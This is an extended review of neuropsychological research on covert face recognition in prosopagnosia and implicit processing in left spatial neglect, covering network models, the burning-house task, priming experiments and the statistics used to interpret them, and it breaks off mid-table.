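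The wording of a direct question may matter too. Greve and Bauer reported in 1990 that when they asked a patient with prosopagnosia which of two faces he preferred, he chose one he had seen earlier in the experiment on about 70% of trials. When they asked him which face he had seen earlier, he was right on only 53%. Healthy people also tend to like what they have met before, so Stone and Valentine suggest that a patient with no sense of familiarity may base his guesses on a faint preference. NR may have done this, though nobody had tested the explanation on him. He repeatedly chose the same subset of famous faces while insisting that he did not know them, as one would expect if he liked those people and was indifferent to the rest.

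### A network with weakened links

Burton, Young and colleagues (1991), in *Understanding covert recognition*, explain PH's results with a computer model in which damage to one set of connections abolishes recognition but not priming or interference. The model, called an interactive activation and competition model, is a network of simple units that excite or inhibit one another. Each familiar face has its own unit, which responds to any recognisable view of that face, and each name has its own unit too. Both connect to a unit for the person, called a person identity node, which connects to units for facts such as "politician" or "British". Connections between groups are excitatory and run in both directions. Within a group, every unit inhibits the others, so one person or one occupation tends to become the most active.

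The model treats a person as familiar when the activation of the person's unit passes a threshold. In networks of this kind, activation *a* changes at each step according to a rule that, for a positive input, has the form

Δa = (max − a) × input − decay × (a − rest)

The first term pushes the activation towards its maximum, and the second pulls it back to its resting level. If the maximum is 1, the resting level −0.1 and the decay rate 0.1, a steady input of 0.10 brings the unit to 0.45, and half that input brings it to about 0.27. With a threshold of 0.4, halving the input prevents recognition, but the unit remains active and excites the units connected to it. This calculation leaves out feedback and inhibition, which the full model includes.

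Burton and colleagues simulated PH's prosopagnosia by weakening the connections from the face units to the person units. A familiar face then activates the unit for that person, but not enough to reach threshold. The unit still passes some activation to the units for facts about the person, and from there to the units for other people who share those facts. This produces priming, because if the name of one of these people comes next, the unit for that person is already partly active and reaches threshold sooner. In the interference task, an unrecognised pop star's face slightly excites the unit for "pop star", which inhibits the unit for "politician" and delays the classification of a politician's name. The connections from names are intact, so the model recognises names normally, as PH did.

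The same model also fits two other patients. MS had prosopagnosia with no sign of covert recognition, which the model would produce if damage to the face units, or to earlier processing, left almost no signal to pass on. ME could tell that people were familiar but could not retrieve information about them, which corresponds to a break between the person units and the stored facts about each person. Choosing where to place the damage once a patient's results are known is easier than predicting them, but a single architecture can accommodate PH, MS and ME.

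The model has no separate awareness system. Its covert and overt responses come from the same person units at different levels of activation. This makes it simpler than Schacter's account, but it depends on an assumption about what the threshold does. A person unit at 0.27 can affect other units, yet the part of the system that answers questions must be unable to use that activation. Because this restriction is built into the model, the model does not explain why a patient cannot base an answer on the weaker activation.

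### A network that learned its faces

Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, put the damage earlier, in the visual processing of the face. Their network represents each face as a pattern of activity across a group of visual units, each name as a pattern across a second group, and knowledge about each person as a pattern across a third. Each unit takes part in many patterns, so no unit stands for a particular person. Two-way connections through intermediate "hidden" units link the face units to the knowledge units and the knowledge units to the name units, so a face can produce a name only through the knowledge units.

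The network started without useful connections and learned them through training. In each round, it received one part of a person's record, such as the face, and settled into a pattern of activity over the other groups of units. It then received the correct patterns for all the groups. The learning rule strengthened the connection between two units if they were active together more in the correct state than in the state the network had settled into, and weakened it if they were active together less. After many rounds with a set of invented people, given any one of a person's three patterns, the network could produce the other two.

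Farah and colleagues then damaged the network by removing some of the visual units. A face now produced a distorted pattern of knowledge and often failed to produce the right name. They tested the damaged network in three ways:

- **Relearning.** They trained it again on pairs of faces and names. It learned the original pairs faster than pairs in which the names had changed places.
- **Settling.** They measured how many steps it took to reach a stable state when it received a face. It settled faster for faces from the original training than for new ones, a counterpart to PH's faster matching of familiar faces.
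- **Priming.** They gave it a face and then a name to classify by occupation. It was faster when the person in the face had the same occupation as the person named.

Training need not restore what the damage destroyed, but it seems to, which makes the relearning result the least obvious. A simplified example shows why restoration is unnecessary. One name unit should reach an activation of 1 when a certain face appears, and the name counts as recognised at 0.8. Ten visual units each contribute 0.1. Removing six leaves a total of 0.4, so the network does not produce the name. Each training trial then removes a quarter of the remaining error, and the unit passes 0.8 on the fourth trial.

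During the original training, the network had to keep somebody else's name off when the face appeared, so each of the ten units contributed −0.1 to that name, and the four survivors contribute −0.4 in total. At the same learning rate, the network needs seven trials to learn this false name. Before retraining, the damaged network produces neither name, but its surviving connections already bring it closer to producing the true one.

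Shared connections add to this advantage in a larger network, because each retraining trial changes connections that also serve other faces. When the pairs are true, these changes tend to fit what remains of the original training, so correcting one pair can improve others, whereas changes for false pairs conflict with the surviving connections and with one another. Hinton and Sejnowski showed in 1986 that retraining a damaged network on some of its associations also improved others that were left out of the retraining.

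Settling and priming both depend on training, which shapes the connections so that the parts of a familiar pattern support each other. When some units are removed, the remaining ones still do this to some extent, so the network reaches a stable state sooner for a familiar face. That state may be too distorted to yield a name but still have enough in common with the pattern for "actor" to speed the classification of another actor's name.

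Savings in relearning are thus poor evidence that a patient's recognition system is intact. *Savings in Relearning Face—Name Associations as Evidence for “Covert Recognition” in Prosopagnosia* made this point in 1992, arguing that the effect is consistent with an impairment of face recognition itself. The effect is also poor evidence for distributed patterns, because in the reduced example it depends only on some of the old connections surviving. A model with one unit for each face could also relearn true pairs faster if damage had weakened its connections without removing them. The 1991 simulations of PH covered priming and interference but not relearning. In 1994, Burton described a version that could learn new faces.

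### The exchange of 1999

Young and Burton (1999), in *Simulating face recognition*, compared the two models. They pointed out that they had developed their own step by step to explain many effects in normal face recognition, whereas Farah and colleagues had created theirs specifically to simulate covert recognition. O'Reilly and Farah replied, and Burton and Young (1999), in *Simulation and explanation*, responded by listing three remaining disagreements: which findings a model has to reproduce, whether distributed representations matter theoretically, and how to explain the recognition that some patients achieve when they see several related faces together. The groups also disagreed about names, partly over whether a model needs separate sets of units for recognising and recalling them, as the 1991 model has.

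A damaged network may not have failed in the same sense as a patient. To show overt recognition, the 1993 network had to produce a name from a face. A patient with prosopagnosia lacks something more basic, the sense that the face is familiar. A network can also fail to produce a complete name while its output is still closer to the right name than to most others. If an experimenter offered two names and counted the one closer to the output as the network's choice, such a network could do well, whereas PH was at or near chance when he had to choose between two faces. To reproduce his dissociation, the network would have to show priming and savings at a level of damage where it also fails a forced choice as badly as he did. Otherwise its "covert" effects might only show that naming is a hard task.

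The 1991 model has the opposite difficulty, because it predicts chance performance in a forced choice between a familiar and an unfamiliar face whenever the person unit's activation is below threshold. Burton and Young wrote that there is "no access to below-threshold activation for the decision mechanism". A patient could then do better than chance only if activation for a few faces occasionally passed the threshold. If Stone and Valentine are right that patients with no sense of familiarity choose correctly slightly more than half the time, this restriction is too strict. Letting the decision mechanism compare two activations below threshold would solve the problem, but the model would then no longer explain why PH scored 51%, unless the comparison were very noisy.

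Stone and Valentine find that the 1993 model does not clearly produce the slight ability either. Farah and colleagues had suggested that a network could detect a familiar face by how fast it settled. But in the published simulations, at some levels of damage, the network no longer settled faster for familiar faces than for unfamiliar ones, even though other covert effects were still present.

### Where the damage lies

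The models also differ on which part of the system is damaged. If the damage is visual, the patient should have trouble perceiving unfamiliar faces as well as familiar ones, and any covert response to familiarity should be slow, because activity builds up slowly in a network with damaged input. Bobes and colleagues had proposed timing as a test of the 1993 model. FE's normal face perception and fast brain response to relatives are better explained by damage after the visual stage.

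A related experiment on FE is more ambiguous. He was poor at saying whether two successive photographs of a stranger with different expressions showed the same person, yet his brain waves differed between matching and mismatching pairs as early as healthy people's did. Bobes and colleagues inferred that his early perception was normal. Stone and Valentine reply that his brain's response about 170 milliseconds after a face appeared was unusually large, which may be a sign of abnormal perception. The second photograph also followed the first without a pause, so FE could have compared them in working memory without storing anything about the first face. In an earlier experiment that required long-term storage, the same research group had concluded that his stored records of faces were impaired. Damage to both perception and storage would fit these findings and would be closer to the 1993 model.

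Young, Humphreys and colleagues, in *Recognition impairments and face imagery*, contrast PH with HJA, who cannot combine the features of a face into a coherent whole and shows no covert recognition in indirect tests. This contrast led to the suggestion that PH's damage lies at a higher level of visual processing than HJA's. The contrast does not refute the 1993 model, which could represent HJA as a network that has lost more of its visual units. Following a point by Young and Ellis, Stone and Valentine say that both models would have difficulty explaining a patient with only moderate prosopagnosia who shows no covert recognition of any kind. If covert responses need less information than overt recognition does, they should survive whenever some overt recognition survives. Stone and Valentine knew of no such patient in 2003.

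Evidence from developmental prosopagnosia gives some support to the idea that the damage lies between a stored face and knowledge of the person. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Face recognition in developmental prosopagnosia* summarises a study that recorded the brain waves of twelve people with the condition while they judged the familiarity of famous and non-famous faces. In six of them, famous faces they failed to recognise produced a wave that researchers link to stored visual memories of individual faces, but not a later wave linked to knowledge about the person. This would be expected if face units responded but passed on too little activation. Yet PH's interference effect depended on knowledge of occupations, so in his case some activation must have reached that knowledge. A weak effect on knowledge might be detectable across hundreds of reaction times but not in a brain wave.

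Covert recognition does not identify the site of the damage, as the case of a woman known as Emma shows. She had a degenerative disease of the temporal lobes and was losing her knowledge of people, whether she saw their faces, heard their voices or read their names. When Sperber and Spinnler first tested her, she recognised no faces but learned true names for them more easily than false ones. This advantage disappeared as the disease progressed. Her first result resembles PH's, but much of her loss was in the knowledge itself rather than in the path from faces to that knowledge.

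This problem extends beyond face recognition. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, criticised the assumption that undamaged parts of the brain continue to work as they did before the injury. In her network, a lesion to the visual units also distorts activity in the units for knowledge and names, because all of them influence one another. Someone who examined only the network's behaviour might conclude that the lesion had cut a connection to awareness, but the network has no such connection. The simulation shows that PH's pattern of results can occur without a separate awareness system, though it cannot show that his brain works like the network.

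### Recognition provoked by related faces

Patient PV recognised a group of politicians after a hint about their occupation and said they were the first faces she had recognised in fifteen years. Pitcher and colleagues recount that Sergent and Poncet repeated the procedure with three other groups. PV named all eight actors but none of the singers or television personalities. When she then saw all the faces one at a time, she recognised nobody, not even the people she had named shortly before.

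Three other patients, including PH, later showed provoked recognition too. Each recognised faces in some categories after failing to recognise the photographs one by one. In 1987, De Haan and colleagues had proposed that such patients have an intact recognition system whose output does not reach awareness. Provoked recognition made it hard to maintain that this output is completely cut off from awareness.

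Weakened connections could explain this. In the 1991 model, the units for eight politicians each send a little activation to the unit for "politician". Together they excite it more than any one of them could, and it sends activation back to all eight. Some person units may then pass the threshold. Telling the patient the occupation has the same effect more directly. Pitcher and colleagues extend this reasoning to Herschel, who recognised some people only when he saw six photographs of them together. They suggest that one photograph might show a characteristic expression and another a characteristic hairstyle, and that both excite the same face unit. In brain scans, the usual face-selective areas responded to faces in Herschel, though less than in other people of his age, which is consistent with a system that is damaged but still working.

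A hint can also help without affecting activation, by reducing the number of possible answers. Suppose that the visual evidence fits the right person 50 times better than it fits each of the others, and that the patient knows 1,000 people, all equally likely. The probability that the best-fitting person is the right one is only about 5%. If the hint leaves 20 candidates, it rises to about 72%. The same evidence from the face, too weak before the hint, is now enough for a reasonable answer. This explanation still requires some information from the face to reach the system that answers questions. It also predicts errors, such as calling an unfamiliar face a politician when the experimenter suggests that occupation, so mixing strangers into the groups would be a useful test.

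Provoked recognition is evidence against complete disconnection, but a system can be both degraded and partly disconnected. The damage in the 1991 model is itself a partial disconnection, between the record of a face and the knowledge of the person. It differs in location and degree from the disconnection that De Haan and colleagues first proposed. A partial break between an intact recognition system and a separate awareness system could also produce provoked recognition, if a stronger signal could cross it. Evidence from patients like PV cannot rule this out. The objection is that this explanation adds an awareness system to account for results that a weakened recognition system can explain alone.

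Any simple account in which activation adds up has difficulty explaining why only some categories work. Perhaps PV's remaining connections were stronger for some people than for others, but neither model predicted that the category of actors would work and that of singers would not. The models explain more easily why the benefit fades. Activation decays once the faces have gone, and the patient will fail again unless the connections have changed. Something did change temporarily in PH, who could still name the individual faces shortly after seeing them in a group but recognised none of them two months later.

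## The burning house: a preference without a reported difference

The evidence that PH knew more about faces than he could say came mostly from differences in reaction time. In spatial neglect, the best-known evidence is a choice between two drawings. Marshall and Halligan (1988), in *Blindsight and insight in visuo-spatial neglect*, showed their patient PS two drawings of a house, identical except for flames coming from the left side of one, the side that PS neglected. She said the houses were the same. *Space-related confabulations after right hemisphere damage* (Bartolomeo, de Vito and Seidel Malkinson, 2017) recounts that, when asked which house she would prefer to live in, she thought it "silly" to choose between identical houses, but always chose the one without flames.

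The question about where to live is the indirect measure, since a patient can answer it without mentioning flames. If the flames influenced PS's choices, her brain had processed something on the left that she could not report. But that influence alone would not establish that she avoided the burning house because fire is dangerous. She might have preferred the other drawing because it was plainer, without registering, even unconsciously, that the extra lines stood for fire.

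The number of choices also matters, because a patient who guesses has a 1 in 32 chance of picking the house without flames five times out of five, but a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking it ten times out of ten. *The Effect of Stimulus Duration and Motor Response in Hemispatial Neglect* (Jelsone-Swain, Smith and Baylis, 2012) describes PS's preference as consistent, which is weaker than "always". Moving the flames to the right provides another check. A patient who notices them there has understood the question and can recognise a drawing of a fire, so neglect is the likely reason for missing them on the left.

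### The choices and reasons of later patients

*Break-Down of Perceptual Awareness in Unilateral Neglect* (Bisiach and Rusconi, 1990) describes four patients who could not find differences on the left side of paired drawings. The differences influenced their preferences only some of the time, and one patient repeatedly chose the burning house because it seemed more spacious. Bisiach and Rusconi also asked the patients to trace the outlines with a finger. This usually did not help, even though the finger crossed the altered detail or followed its contour. Failure to explore that part of the page therefore does not fully explain why the patients missed the differences.

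Manning and Kartsounis (1993) reported a man who chose the house without flames and explained that it had an extra fireplace. Doricchi, Incoccia and Galati (1997) studied 13 patients with neglect. Some of those who chose the house without flames said they had no particular reason, because the two houses were the same. Others called their choice "better" or "bigger", or said that it "worked better".

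Neurologists call such false explanations confabulations when the patient does not intend to deceive. Manning and Kartsounis suggested that the confabulations reflect how much the patient has preconsciously registered on the left. The fireplace is the most suggestive example because it relates to fire, but the man attributed it to the house without flames. Size is no more reliable as a clue. The flames enlarge the outline of the burning house, which fits the answer of Bisiach and Rusconi's patient, but some of Doricchi and colleagues' patients gave size as their reason for choosing the other house. People can also invent a reason for a random choice. To find out whether the reasons contain any information about the flames, an experimenter would have to compare them with the reasons patients give for choosing between two drawings that are actually identical.

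Bartolomeo and colleagues explain the confabulations with an idea that Geschwind proposed in 1965. The right hemisphere still processes the left side of the picture and influences the choice, but the left hemisphere, which controls speech, does not receive this information and makes up an explanation. A split-brain patient provides the model. Experimenters showed a snow scene to his right hemisphere and a bird's claw to his left. His left hand picked out a shovel to go with the snow, but his left hemisphere had seen only the claw, and he said that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken house.

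In neglect, this hypothesis predicts that patients will either confabulate or have no explanation for their choice. A guessing patient would probably do the same, so the reasons patients give can hardly test the hypothesis. Bartolomeo and colleagues offer a better test. If the hypothesis is right, patients who confabulate should have poorer communication between the hemispheres than patients who do not.

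### PC, who preferred the house on fire

Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues (2018), in *Different patterns of confabulation in left visuo-spatial neglect*, gave the task to PC, a 70-year-old businessman with left neglect after a stroke in the right temporal and parietal lobes. They used nine pairs of drawings, each pair differing on the left. In each of five daily sessions, they showed him the houses twelve times, alternating which one was on top, and each of the other pairs once. Ten healthy people of similar age and education named every difference correctly.

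On all 60 trials, PC said that the houses were different and chose the one with the flames. His choices were too consistent to be chance, and a habit of choosing the upper or lower drawing cannot explain them because the positions alternated. Yet he never identified the flames. When the examiner pointed at them and asked whether they could be fire, he said no, because fire goes up. When told that it did go up, he replied that it ought to be coming out of the fireplace and an upper window, though the drawing had no such window.

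PC gave a reason for his choice on 50 of the trials. He mentioned a pergola 18 times, grapes 11 times and a little plant 8 times. On other trials he said that the house was cleaner or more linear, and once that the people there cooked better food. A climbing plant against a wall could look much like flames in a black-and-white drawing, so PC probably saw the flames but misidentified them. If so, most of his explanations described what he thought was there, rather than being invented to cover a gap. Unlike PS, he reported a difference between the drawings. His case shows that a patient can distinguish the drawings perfectly, and choose between them with complete consistency, without knowing that one contains a fire.

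Two other pairs produced a pattern closer to PS's. PC said in every session that a whole banknote and one with its left part missing were the same, but chose the whole one all five times. He also called a whole cow and a cow without its left part the same on four occasions, and chose the whole cow each time. The probability that nine independent guesses would all favour the whole object is 1 in 512, but these choices were probably not independent, since they came from only two pairs. Dalla Barba and colleagues also mention alternating the positions only for the houses. If the whole banknote was always in the same place, PC could have chosen it five times without distinguishing the two.

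Always choosing the drawing with more on its left would produce all of PC's choices in these three pairs. The burning house has flames added on the left, while the altered banknote and cow each have something missing there. Someone who followed this rule would choose the intact banknote, which seems sensible, and the burning house, which seems reckless, without needing to know what any of the drawings showed.

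Dalla Barba and colleagues examined PC's brain scans for signs of the disconnection that Geschwind's hypothesis requires. The connections between the hemispheres were relatively spared, and the clearest damage was to the right arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links the temporal lobe with the parietal and frontal lobes. Dalla Barba and colleagues suggest that the visual pathway along the underside of PC's brain still processed the left of each drawing, but that the result could not reach the networks that direct attention. This explanation may fit his responses to the banknotes, but it fits his responses to the houses less well, because he did notice a difference between them. PC also confabulated about his past in a standard test, but they doubt that this tendency explains his answers, because patients who confabulate about their memories do not usually do so when describing a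 picture in front of them.

### A replication with 54 stroke survivors

Single cases cannot show how common the effect is. In *Burning houses revisited*, Moore, Hobden and colleagues (2025) tested 54 stroke survivors, 21 with neglect, without selecting them by lesion location. They preregistered their analyses. In a computerised and extended version of the task, patients said whether two pictures were the same or different and then which they preferred. On the critical trials, one picture was intact and the other had either fire or shading added on one side.

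In the registered analysis, one patient reliably preferred the intact pictures while reporting that the two versions were identical. This is the pattern that made PS famous, but this patient did not have neglect. Moore and colleagues then ran exploratory analyses with adjusted criteria and found five more patients with the pattern, only one of whom showed signs of neglect.

With this many patients, some will appear to have a preference by chance. The table gives the probabilities for people who guess on every trial, assuming their guesses are independent and equally likely to be either picture.

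| Choices of the intact picture | One guessing patient | At least one of 54 guessing patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 5 | 3.1% | 82% |
| 8 or more out of 10 | 5.5% | 95% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 15 or more out of 20 | 2.1% | 68% |

Five consistent choices would be mildly surprising in a patient chosen beforehand, but if 54 patients are guessing, the probability that at least one makes them is 82%. More generally, if each of 54 guessing patients has a 5% chance of passing a test for a preference, between two and three will pass on average, and the probability that at least one does is 94%. These figures are upper limits for the burning house effect, because a patient must also say that the pictures are the same. If only 15 patients said so, the 82% would fall to 38%.

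The same arithmetic applies to the published single cases, except that nobody knows how many patients researchers tried informally before finding one worth reporting. The five exploratory patients are also weaker evidence than the registered one, because adjusting the criteria after an analysis makes a chance success more likely. Even so, a patient who makes enough consistent choices is convincing evidence no matter how many others were tested. If 54 patients were all guessing, the probability that at least one would score 20 out of 20 is about 1 in 19,000.

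Counting all six patients, the pattern occurred in 1 of the 21 people with neglect and in 5 of the 33 without it. This difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = .39), so it does not show that the effect is rarer in neglect. The effect does seem uncommon in neglect, since the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for 1 in 21 is about 24%. The rate could be higher among patients who miss the difference between the houses, because those who notice the flames cannot show a covert preference.

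The five patients without neglect also raise doubts about the direct question, because neglect cannot explain why they called the pictures the same. They may have noticed a faint difference but had too strict a criterion for reporting it. Or they may have taken "the same" to mean that both pictures showed the same object, which is a reasonable description of a house with and without shading. A forced choice, such as asking which picture has something added, would be a fairer direct test. If patients were at chance on that question but still reliably preferred the intact picture, caution could not explain the result.

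Other indirect measures have failed to show covert processing in groups of patients with neglect. An earlier report described one patient who denied seeing targets on the neglected side so quickly that he or she seemed to have detected them. Jelsone-Swain and colleagues looked for such denials in twelve patients, who searched a screen for an X and answered aloud or by pressing a button. When the patients missed an X on the affected side, they responded as they did when there was no X. Each version of the task had only about five patients, so Jelsone-Swain and colleagues could have missed a small effect, but they found no sign of the large one in the original case.

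### Fire, shading and meaning

Shading one side of a picture of a house changes the picture, as fire does, but does not make the house dangerous to live in. If patients avoid the burning house because they covertly understand that it is burning, they should avoid it much more than a shaded house. If they only prefer a picture without additions, or one whose two sides match, they should avoid both houses about equally.

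All six of Moore and colleagues' patients preferred intact pictures to shaded ones much as they preferred them to burning ones. Moore and colleagues conclude that covert processing of the meaning of fire probably did not cause the preference. The patients may still have had covert knowledge, because something about the added marks influenced their choices even though they denied seeing any difference. But they may have registered only a difference in darkness or symmetry, which takes far less processing than recognising fire and judging it a threat.

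This conclusion is not certain. With so few patients, a modest extra aversion to fire would be hard to detect. Shading may also carry meaning, since a dark patch on a house can look like soot or damp. Using the same flames in a drawing where they belong, such as on a barbecue, would avoid the second problem. Someone who understands the pictures should prefer the house without flames and the barbecue with them, while a patient who only dislikes extra marks would reject the flames in both.

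In their 2000 case report *Implicit functional-semantic evaluation of object symmetry and contralesional visual denial*, Doricchi and Galati argue that meaning can survive on the neglected side. Their patient had damage limited to white matter in the upper parietal and occipital region, and showed clear implicit processing of the neglected side of line drawings, which they describe as a correct semantic analysis of whether the drawings were symmetrical. But a visual system can detect symmetry from shape alone, so the claim needs evidence that the patient treated the same asymmetry differently in different objects, and accepted, for example, a teapot with a handle on only one side but not a pair of spectacles with only one lens.

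## Comparing and priming with stimuli that patients fail to notice

A patient's preference for one drawing over another is weak evidence of what they have registered on the neglected side. Researchers can learn more by asking the patient to compare an unnoticed item with a visible one, or by measuring how an unnoticed item affects the response to the next item. In most of these experiments, two items appear side by side for a fifth of a second or less, too briefly for the patient to look from one to the other.

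### Comparing items on the two sides

Volpe, LeDoux and Gazzaniga (1979), in *Information processing of visual stimuli in an 'extinguished' field*, asked four patients with extinction and parietal lobe tumours whether two such items were the same or different. The patients judged the pairs accurately, although they often did not know what had appeared on the left and at times denied that anything had. In their 1994 retelling, Gazzaniga and colleagues sharpened the contrast by reporting that the patients easily named the item on the right and denied having seen the other. This difference matters because a patient who noticed something on the left but could not identify it was still aware of it.

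Farah, Monheit and Wallace objected in 1991 that comparing two items requires less information than naming one. Someone who sees a comb on the right, and registers only that the thing on the left was round, can correctly answer "different" without identifying it as an apple.

A simple calculation shows how large the resulting gap can be. Suppose there are 16 objects, each with a unique combination of four yes-or-no features, and half the pairs shown match. The patient sees the object on the right clearly but registers only some features of the one on the left. He answers "same" unless one of those features differs. When he has to name the object on the left, or choose between its name and that of another of the 16, he guesses among the options that fit the features he registered.

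| Features registered on the left | Correct names | Correct "same" or "different" | Correct choices between two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 50% | 50% |
| One | 13% | 77% | 77% |
| Two | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| Three | 50% | 97% | 97% |
| Four | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With two features, the patient compares objects with 90% accuracy but names only a quarter of them, although he uses the same information in both tasks. If the experimenter offers him two names to choose from instead of asking for one, the difference in accuracy disappears.

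Farah and her colleagues tested the objection in two ways. They first covered the left side of the display with a translucent sheet, and healthy people compared the items much better than they named the blurred ones. They then tested patients with extinction, but replaced free naming with a choice between two alternatives. The patients did about as well at this as at comparing, so the dissociation disappeared.

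That result means that good comparisons combined with poor naming are not evidence of covert knowledge. It does not prove that the patients were aware of the items on the left, because a patient may choose correctly between two names while insisting that he saw nothing, as people with blindsight do.

### Replies to the objection

A later experiment by Verfaellie and colleagues (1995), described in *Aware and Unaware Perception in Hemispatial Neglect* (Esterman, McGlinchey-Berroth and colleagues, 2002), directly compared matching with forced choice. Patients with neglect judged whether an item on the left matched one on the right, and in a separate task picked out the left-hand item from two choices in the middle of the screen. Some patients picked at chance but matched above chance, which suggests covert knowledge. Others performed equally well in both tasks, above chance.

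Chance alone would produce some patients of the first kind. A patient with a true success rate of 60% in both tasks, given 40 trials of each, would score significantly above chance in matching but not in picking about one time in five. The other patients are hard to interpret because partial awareness of the items or unconscious information may have guided their picks. A forced choice therefore does not measure awareness alone, although it is fairer than naming.

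Berti, Allport and colleagues made the comparison harder in *Levels of processing for visual stimuli in an "extinguished" field* (1992). Surgeons had removed part of their patient E.M.'s right temporal lobe to stop her seizures. She could name the object in a photograph that appeared alone on either side for 150 milliseconds. When two photographs appeared together, she often could not name the object on the left, but she could judge whether the two objects had the same name. She remained above chance when the photographs showed one object from two viewpoints, and even when they showed two objects of the same kind that did not look alike.

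E.M. could not have made those last judgements by matching shapes, so a crude visual impression was not enough, and she must have registered something about the kind of object on the left. The objection to the direct test remains, because that test was still free naming. Someone who has gathered only that the object was a piece of furniture can reject a match with a dog but may be unable to say "chair".

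Driver, Vuilleumier and colleagues (2001) review extinction in *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging and Evoked Potential Correlates of Conscious and Unconscious Vision*. They report that patients miss the left-hand item less often when the two items form a single figure, and more often when the items are separate but identical in the property the patients have to report. The brain must therefore relate the two items before the patient loses awareness of one.

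Same-different tasks are harder to interpret if patients miss the left-hand item more often when the two items are identical. Suppose a patient sees equal numbers of identical and different pairs, misses the left-hand item in 80% of the identical pairs and 50% of the different ones, and answers "same" whenever he notices only one item. On the trials where he missed the left-hand item, he would be right 62% of the time without comparing the items. To rule this out, an experimenter has to show that patients also answer "different" correctly when they have noticed nothing on the left.

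### Priming by pictures and words

Priming experiments do not require patients to compare stimuli or answer questions about the left side. McGlinchey-Berroth and colleagues (1993) flashed a picture on one side and then showed a string of letters in the centre, and patients with neglect decided whether the letters spelled a word. They were faster when the word was related to the picture, even if the picture had appeared on the left. The amount of priming was similar in patients and healthy people and did not depend reliably on the side of the picture. Rafal's example of the baseball and the bat has the same structure. Also in 1993, Làdavas, Paladini and Cubelli reported priming between associated words in a single patient with left neglect.

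Patients may say they saw nothing because they are cautious, so both groups of experimenters also checked that they had not identified the primes by testing whether they could tell the left-hand items apart. *Semantic processing and orthographic specificity in hemispatial neglect* (McGlinchey-Berroth, Milberg and colleagues, 1996) describes a test in which a word appeared on one side and patients had to say which of two words it had been. They performed at chance when the word had appeared on the left, yet related words on the left still primed their responses.

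This control largely meets the objection about free naming, since the patient has only two words to choose from. It still does not match the priming task exactly, because the patient has to retain whatever he registered until he has read both alternatives, and a faint trace might fade in that time. To produce priming, the trace needs to last only until the next word appears.

The 1996 experiments also tested how much detail the patients had registered. The word "tea" primes "cup". If a patient registers only some of the letters, "pea" should prime "cup" too, though perhaps less strongly. But patients responded more slowly to "cup" after "pea" on the left than after an unrelated word. McGlinchey-Berroth and colleagues conclude that the patients had processed every letter, and propose that the brain inhibits words that resemble the one it is reading.

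A rough impression of a few letters cannot easily explain why two words that differ in one letter had opposite effects. But the slowing was not an obvious prediction, and the proposed inhibition explains it after the fact. It is safer to conclude only that the patients registered the difference between "tea" and "pea". Even this is remarkable, since they performed at chance when they had to say which of two words had appeared.

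### Neglected numbers

*Semantic processing of neglected numbers* (Sackur, Naccache and colleagues, 2008) gives enough detail to compare the size of a priming effect with the sensitivity of the direct test. Four women with left neglect decided whether a number in the centre of the screen was larger or smaller than 5. Just before it, another number appeared on the left or right for 200 milliseconds, with a pattern made from scrambled letters on the other side. The numbers were 1, 4, 6 and 9, shown as digits or as French words.

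The patients responded 68 milliseconds faster when the first number was on the same side of 5 as the second. The effect did not differ significantly between left and right, though with four patients, only a large difference would have been significant. It also did not depend on whether the two numbers were in the same format (both digits or both words), so visual resemblance does not explain it. Because the same four numbers served as primes and targets, the patients could have learned to link each shape with a button without processing its meaning. But the effect was already present in the first 32 trials, which left little time for learning.

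Afterwards, none of the women reported having seen numbers on the left. In a direct test, they had to say whether each trial contained one number or two. Their sensitivity (d′) was 2.36 for numbers on the right and 1.12 for numbers on the left, well above chance. Sackur and colleagues attribute the score on the left to unconscious processing, because other patients with neglect can count items that they cannot locate or identify. They may be right, but if we take poor scores on a direct test to show that patients were unaware, and good scores to show unconscious processing, no score could count against the claim that patients processed the numbers unconsciously.

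A stricter test was therefore necessary. One patient, SA, had to say whether the first number itself was larger or smaller than 5. Her d′ was 2.3 on the right and 0 on the left, which looks like a clear dissociation from her priming effect of 80 milliseconds.

However, the number was on the left in only about 32 of the test's 64 trials. With so few trials, a measured d′ of 0 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.9 to 0.9. The priming effect, with both sides combined, was only about a quarter of the standard deviation of SA's reaction times. An effect that small can arise from very little information, as it could have in PH. SA could have had this much information available for report and still shown no sign of it in 32 guesses. Because reaction times are noisy, the neglected numbers may have carried more information than the priming effect suggests, but her results do not establish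 that they did.

SA also said she sometimes saw words, though not number words, on top of the scrambled pattern on the right. The pattern appeared on the right only when the number was on the left. She may have been reading words into the scrambled letters, or she may have been partly aware of the word on the left and seen it in the wrong place.

The results of another experiment with numbers are harder to explain by faint awareness. Sackur and colleagues describe a patient whom Rusconi and colleagues (2006) asked to judge whether a number was odd or even. Before each number, a pair of digits appeared on the left or right, and sometimes the number was their product, as with 2 and 5 before 10. Healthy people respond more slowly after such a pair. The patient was also slower when the pair was on the right, but was faster when it was on the left. Rusconi and colleagues suggest that the brain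 multiplies the digits automatically and inhibits the answer only when the person is conscious of them.

If neglect only made the digits fainter, the patient should have shown a smaller version of the normal effect, not the reverse. But this result comes from one patient, and healthy people might show the same reversal with very faint digits. Testing them would be a simple way to find out whether the reversal is a sign of unconscious processing or of weak input.

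### Inclusion and exclusion

Esterman and colleagues also looked for an effect that awareness should reverse, but they produced it through the task instructions. They used a method that Jacoby developed to separate conscious from unconscious influences on memory. Ten patients with neglect and fourteen healthy people saw a line drawing on one side for 200 milliseconds, opposite a meaningless picture made from jumbled fragments. A two-letter stem such as "tr" then appeared in the centre. Participants had to complete the stem with the name of the drawn object in the inclusion task, and with the name of any other object in the exclusion task.

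If the patient knew the picture showed a train, he would say "train" in the inclusion task and something else, such as "tree", in the exclusion task. If the picture influenced him without his awareness, "train" would tend to come to mind in both tasks, and he would have no reason to reject it in the exclusion task. Completing the stem with the forbidden name is therefore a sign of unaware perception.

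Let A be the probability that the person perceives the picture with awareness, and U the probability that it influences the answer without awareness. The method assumes that the two are independent. The proportions of stems completed with the picture's name in the inclusion task (I) and the exclusion task (E) are then

I = A + U(1 − A)

E = U(1 − A)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives A = I − E, and then U = E/(1 − A). For pictures on the patients' left, A is 0.319 − 0.194 = 0.125, and U is 0.194/0.875, or about 0.22.

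| | Inclusion (I) | Exclusion (E) | Aware (A) | Unaware (U) |
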